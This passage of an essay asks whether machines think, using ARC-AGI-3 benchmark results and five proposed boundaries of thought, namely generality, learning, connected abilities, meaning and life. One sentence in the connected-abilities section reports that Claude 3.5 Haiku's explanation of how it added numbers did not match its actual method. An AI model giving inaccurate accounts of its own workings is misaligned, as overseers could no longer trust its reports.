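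Language models have improved quickly on these games, but their scores depend heavily on the set-up. ARC Prize's announcement of the September results, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two scores for the same model, one for each set-up. The Standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

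| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard or official set-up | With hidden reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI published the higher figure for Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the gain as a tripling, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. Astra's two figures are easier to compare because ARC Prize measured both. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" when the set-up kept its earlier work. That is 34 points higher than its score in the Standard set-up at maximum effort.

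It is hard to say which set-up is fairer. Software written for particular games can make a model look far more capable than it is. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet distinguishes this kind of help from general settings that any customer can use, which he accepts. The human players could remember their thinking from the previous move, so if the same conditions should apply to people and machines, a model should keep its reasoning too. But the people had no scratch pad, and the Standard set-up gives models something like one.

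Practice is another complication, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company may have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof. On a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

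When the set-up kept its reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it can work out unfamiliar rules from little experience of a game. But the test counts only moves, while Chollet's formula also counts what a system knew beforehand, and Astra had learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The 99.9% run also cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

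### Five boundaries and seven cases

People who deny that a calculator thinks usually name some further requirement for thinking. That requirement should not exclude anything that clearly thinks. We should be able to check whether a system meets it, and have some reason to believe that it matters to thinking. By Hauser's rule, it must also apply to people as strictly as to machines.

The table tests five proposed boundaries on the main cases. "Lookup table" here means Block's conversation machine. The table includes a cat and an infant as checks because most people believe both think, although neither can add 36 and 59.

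| Boundary | Thermostat | Calculator | Lookup table | Language model | Adult human | Cat | Infant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | No | No | In conversation | Wide but uneven | Yes | No | No |
| Learning | No | No | No | Within limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Connected abilities | No | Slightly | No | Many | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Meaning of its own | Disputed | Disputed | Doubtful | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
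| Life | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Generality

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes proposed two ways to tell a machine from a person. First, a machine might utter words, such as crying out when someone touched it in a certain place, but it could never answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. Second, it might do some things better than people, as a clock keeps time better, but it would fail at others. He called reason "a universal instrument which can serve for all kinds of situations". A machine, he thought, needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, and in practice nobody could build in enough of them to handle everything that happens in life.

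This is a good argument against lookup tables, which need a separate entry for each situation, but a poor one against machines in general. A calculator uses the same few gates for all 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers, and a programmable computer can run any program that fits in its memory. Hauser quotes Turing's remark that programmable computers "can mimic any discrete state machine". But a laptop that runs only a calculator program is no more general than a calculator, so generality depends on what the program can do.

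Requiring generality for thinking excludes too much. Neither a cat nor an infant can hold a conversation or cope with every kind of situation. Descartes accepted that cats don't think. Hauser's milder requirement of flexibility would include the cat and exclude the calculator, but someone would have to say how much flexibility is enough.

Generality is easy to test, at least roughly. Descartes cared about it because he treated a machine's failures as a sign that it acted from the arrangement of its parts rather than from understanding. That makes generality evidence of thought rather than part of what thought is. Language models now give sensible answers to most of what people say to them, so anyone who accepts Descartes's evidence but denies that models think has to explain why it no longer counts.

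### Learning

Experience changes what a cat or an infant does, but it doesn't change how a calculator adds. Learning is also a reason to credit a system with its own success. A child who can carry when adding worked out the method or at least learned it, while a calculator has the method only because an engineer put it there.

Requiring a thinker to learn excludes some thinking, because some people with severe amnesia form no lasting memories and can still follow a short argument. Someone could reply that these people learned to reason earlier. But a language model also learned its skills earlier, during training, so this reply lets the model qualify even after its weights stop changing. A stricter requirement would be to learn while thinking, but it is hard to see why thinking about a familiar route should require learning anything new.

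Requiring learning would also count some very simple devices as thinkers. Some thermostats record when people turn the heating up and down, and after a week or so they follow the pattern by themselves. Few people would say that this learning makes them think. The requirement could be limited to more difficult learning, as in Chollet's measure, but it would then have to specify how much learning is enough.

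Learning is easier to check for than most of the other proposed boundaries, though behaviour alone can mislead. Block's machine would seem to have learned an interrogator's name, but someone who looked inside would find its table unchanged.

### Connected abilities

A cat that hears a tin opening can remember where its bowl is, go there and wait. It uses what it hears and remembers to get something it wants. A system whose abilities are connected like this can use the same information for several purposes, which is closely related to what people mean by a belief. Someone who believes that it is raining can use that belief to decide to take an umbrella, cancel a picnic or correct a friend. A state that could lead to only one of these actions would be more like a reflex.

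Researchers can test for such connections by changing one piece of information and checking whether performance on other tasks changes too. Language models have passed some of these tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, used the same features to add numbers and to work out when journal articles were published, though its explanation of how it added was not connected to its actual method.

Human abilities are not fully connected either. Rapaport mentions the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that some mental processes are modules, which work largely without access to the rest of what a person knows. In an optical illusion, for example, two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length. So the requirement can't be that every ability connects with every other.

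This boundary admits the cat and, to a lesser extent, the infant, who may turn to look for the source of a voice. It excludes the thermostat, whose state affects one switch, and Block's machine, which only looks up its place in a table. The calculator is a less clear case. It can add 36 and 59 and multiply the result by 2, so the result of one operation feeds into another, which could support the claim that calculators think slightly. However, the user has to choose the operations, and all of them are arithmetic.

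But this small connection doesn't make the calculator's result a belief, because the result can't affect anything outside the sum. The boundary of thinking is vague, like the boundary of baldness, but a calculator seems to fall outside it, just as someone with very few hairs still counts as bald. A current language model's abilities are much more connected. If thinking requires connected abilities, the case that language models think is considerably stronger than the case that calculators do.

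### Meaning

Meaning has the clearest link to thinking, because a thought has to be about something. Requiring it also doesn't exclude anything that clearly thinks. Hardly anyone doubts that people's thoughts have meaning of their own, and most would say the same of a cat looking for its bowl.

Meaning is a good reason to ask whether a machine thinks, but it is a poor test until philosophers agree on where meaning comes from. Checking for meaning requires a theory of its source, and the theories give different answers. Theories that base meaning on a direct connection with the world favour the thermostat, theories that allow it to be borrowed from people who use the words favour the language model, and Searle's theory, which bases it on causal powers, favours the brain.

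### Life

Of the five proposed boundaries, only life separates every machine from every person and animal. It is usually easy to check, except in cases such as viruses. It excludes no known thinker, but only because people have so far been sure of thought only in living things. Similarly, until inventors built the first calculating machines in the seventeenth century, only living things could carry a 1 when adding.

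The British neuroscientist Anil Seth has developed the most detailed argument for the importance of life, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives. Its most basic predictions concern the state of the body, such as its temperature and blood chemistry, and serve to keep the body alive. Seth thinks that emotions and the feeling of being a self arise from this regulation, which extends down to single cells that constantly rebuild themselves and use energy to stay intact. Engineers can separate a computer's program from the machine that runs it, but Seth doubts that anyone could do this with a brain, because what its cells do is closely tied to keeping them alive. Just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet, a simulation of these processes might lack consciousness.

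Seth presents this view as plausible but unproven. It is also about consciousness, and he warns against assuming that consciousness and intelligence go together. If he is right, a language model might reason about a sum or a proof without ever feeling anything. Anyone who uses his argument to show that models don't think must also assume that nothing can think without being conscious.

Being alive is not enough for thinking, since moss is alive and does not think. Without the link to consciousness, it is also unclear why metabolism should matter to working out 36 + 59. Life may matter because it gives a creature goals, as an infant's need for milk gives it something to want. But then the requirement would be having goals, and someone would have to show that only living things can have them.

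### How an amount can become a kind

Several of these boundaries do not specify how much is enough. More of the same could also produce something new, as in Turing's comparison of a mind with an atomic pile near its critical size. The threshold in his comparison is the point at which each idea prompts, on average, one more idea.

A simple model shows how a small change could cross it. Suppose that a mind links each idea to 20 others, that it follows each link with probability *p*, and that ideas never repeat. Each idea then prompts an average of 20*p* others. Let *q* be the chance that a train of thought eventually dies out. For that to happen, each of the 20 links must either go unused, with probability 1 − *p*, or lead to a train that itself dies out, with probability *pq*. So

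*q* = (1 − *p* + *pq*)²⁰,

where *q* is the smallest solution between 0 and 1.

| Chance of following each link | Ideas prompted on average | Chance of an endless train of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 33% |
| 7% | 1.4 | 53% |

Going from 4% to 5% makes trains of thought longer, but they all still end, while going from 5% to 6% makes it possible for one to go on forever. The links change only in degree, and that change explains the new property, so Adler would call the resulting difference in kind superficial.

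The model does not show that real minds work like this. It also gives the gradient argument's critics only limited support. Turing's threshold separates minds that develop an idea from minds that have one but don't develop it, and he put most people in the second group. It therefore gives no reason to deny that a cat or a dull person thinks. A calculator isn't clearly on the scale at all, since its results lead to nothing more unless someone presses another key. A program could feed a language model's output back to it forever, but endless repetitive text would not be what Turing had in mind.

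### Darwin and his critics

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". Descartes had already described how someone might reach this view in a 1642 reply that Hauser quotes. People who take thought to be only bodily motion, he said, see the same sorts of motion in animals, so they would be justified in concluding that animals have the same type of mind as people, but less reason. Descartes agreed that this conclusion followed but rejected the view that thought is only bodily motion.

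In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli rejected Darwin's claim. They accepted that human brains evolved gradually from those of other animals but argued that there is still a deep break between human and animal minds. Many animals respond to relations they can perceive, such as one stick being longer than another. Penn and colleagues argued that only humans can reason about a relation apart from the particular things it relates. A person can see that a glove is to a hand as a sock is to a foot, and can apply the same relation to things that look nothing like clothes.

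Experiments on "same" and "different" illustrate the dispute. Pigeons can learn to peck one button when 16 pictures are all the same and another when all 16 are different, but they do worse with fewer different pictures, although two different pictures are just as different as 16. They may be responding to the amount of variety, which is log₂ *n* bits for *n* different pictures. Sixteen different pictures have 4 bits of variety, two have 1, and any number of identical pictures have none. A pigeon could therefore sort the large displays correctly without any idea of sameness.

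One of the best pieces of evidence against this claim comes from crows. In *Crows spontaneously exhibit analogical reasoning*, Anna Smirnova and colleagues (2015) trained two hooded crows to choose a card that matched a sample. They then showed the crows a sample with a pair of shapes and two cards with other pairs. If the shapes in the sample matched, the crow had to choose the card with two matching shapes, even though those shapes weren't in the sample. The crows succeeded without training on this kind of problem. Penn and colleagues could answer that variety explains this result too, since a matching pair has none and a mismatched pair has 1 bit. The experiment therefore weakens their claim but does not refute it.

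Even if they are right, the difference they describe is between two sorts of mind, since they credit other animals with minds. Their argument therefore gives no reason to deny that cats think. It does show how human thought could differ in kind from a cat's even though evolution produced it in small steps.

Their boundary also gives an unexpected result for language models. In 2023 Holyoak himself, with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu, reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of their analogy tests. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell later changed some of the problems, for example by putting the alphabet in an unfamiliar order, and found that people coped with the changes much better than GPT models. Newer models are stronger. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, in which the test-taker must infer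 a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one.

That score may partly reflect practice. The ARC Prize Foundation believes leading models have trained on similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. In one test, the foundation gave Gemini 3 grids of plain numbers, and the model's reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had told it the colour code. This makes the score weaker evidence of general ability, but still evidence that models can reason about relations in ways no cat can. If that ability marks a difference in kind, a language model may be on the human side and a cat on the other, even though most people are much surer that the cat thinks.
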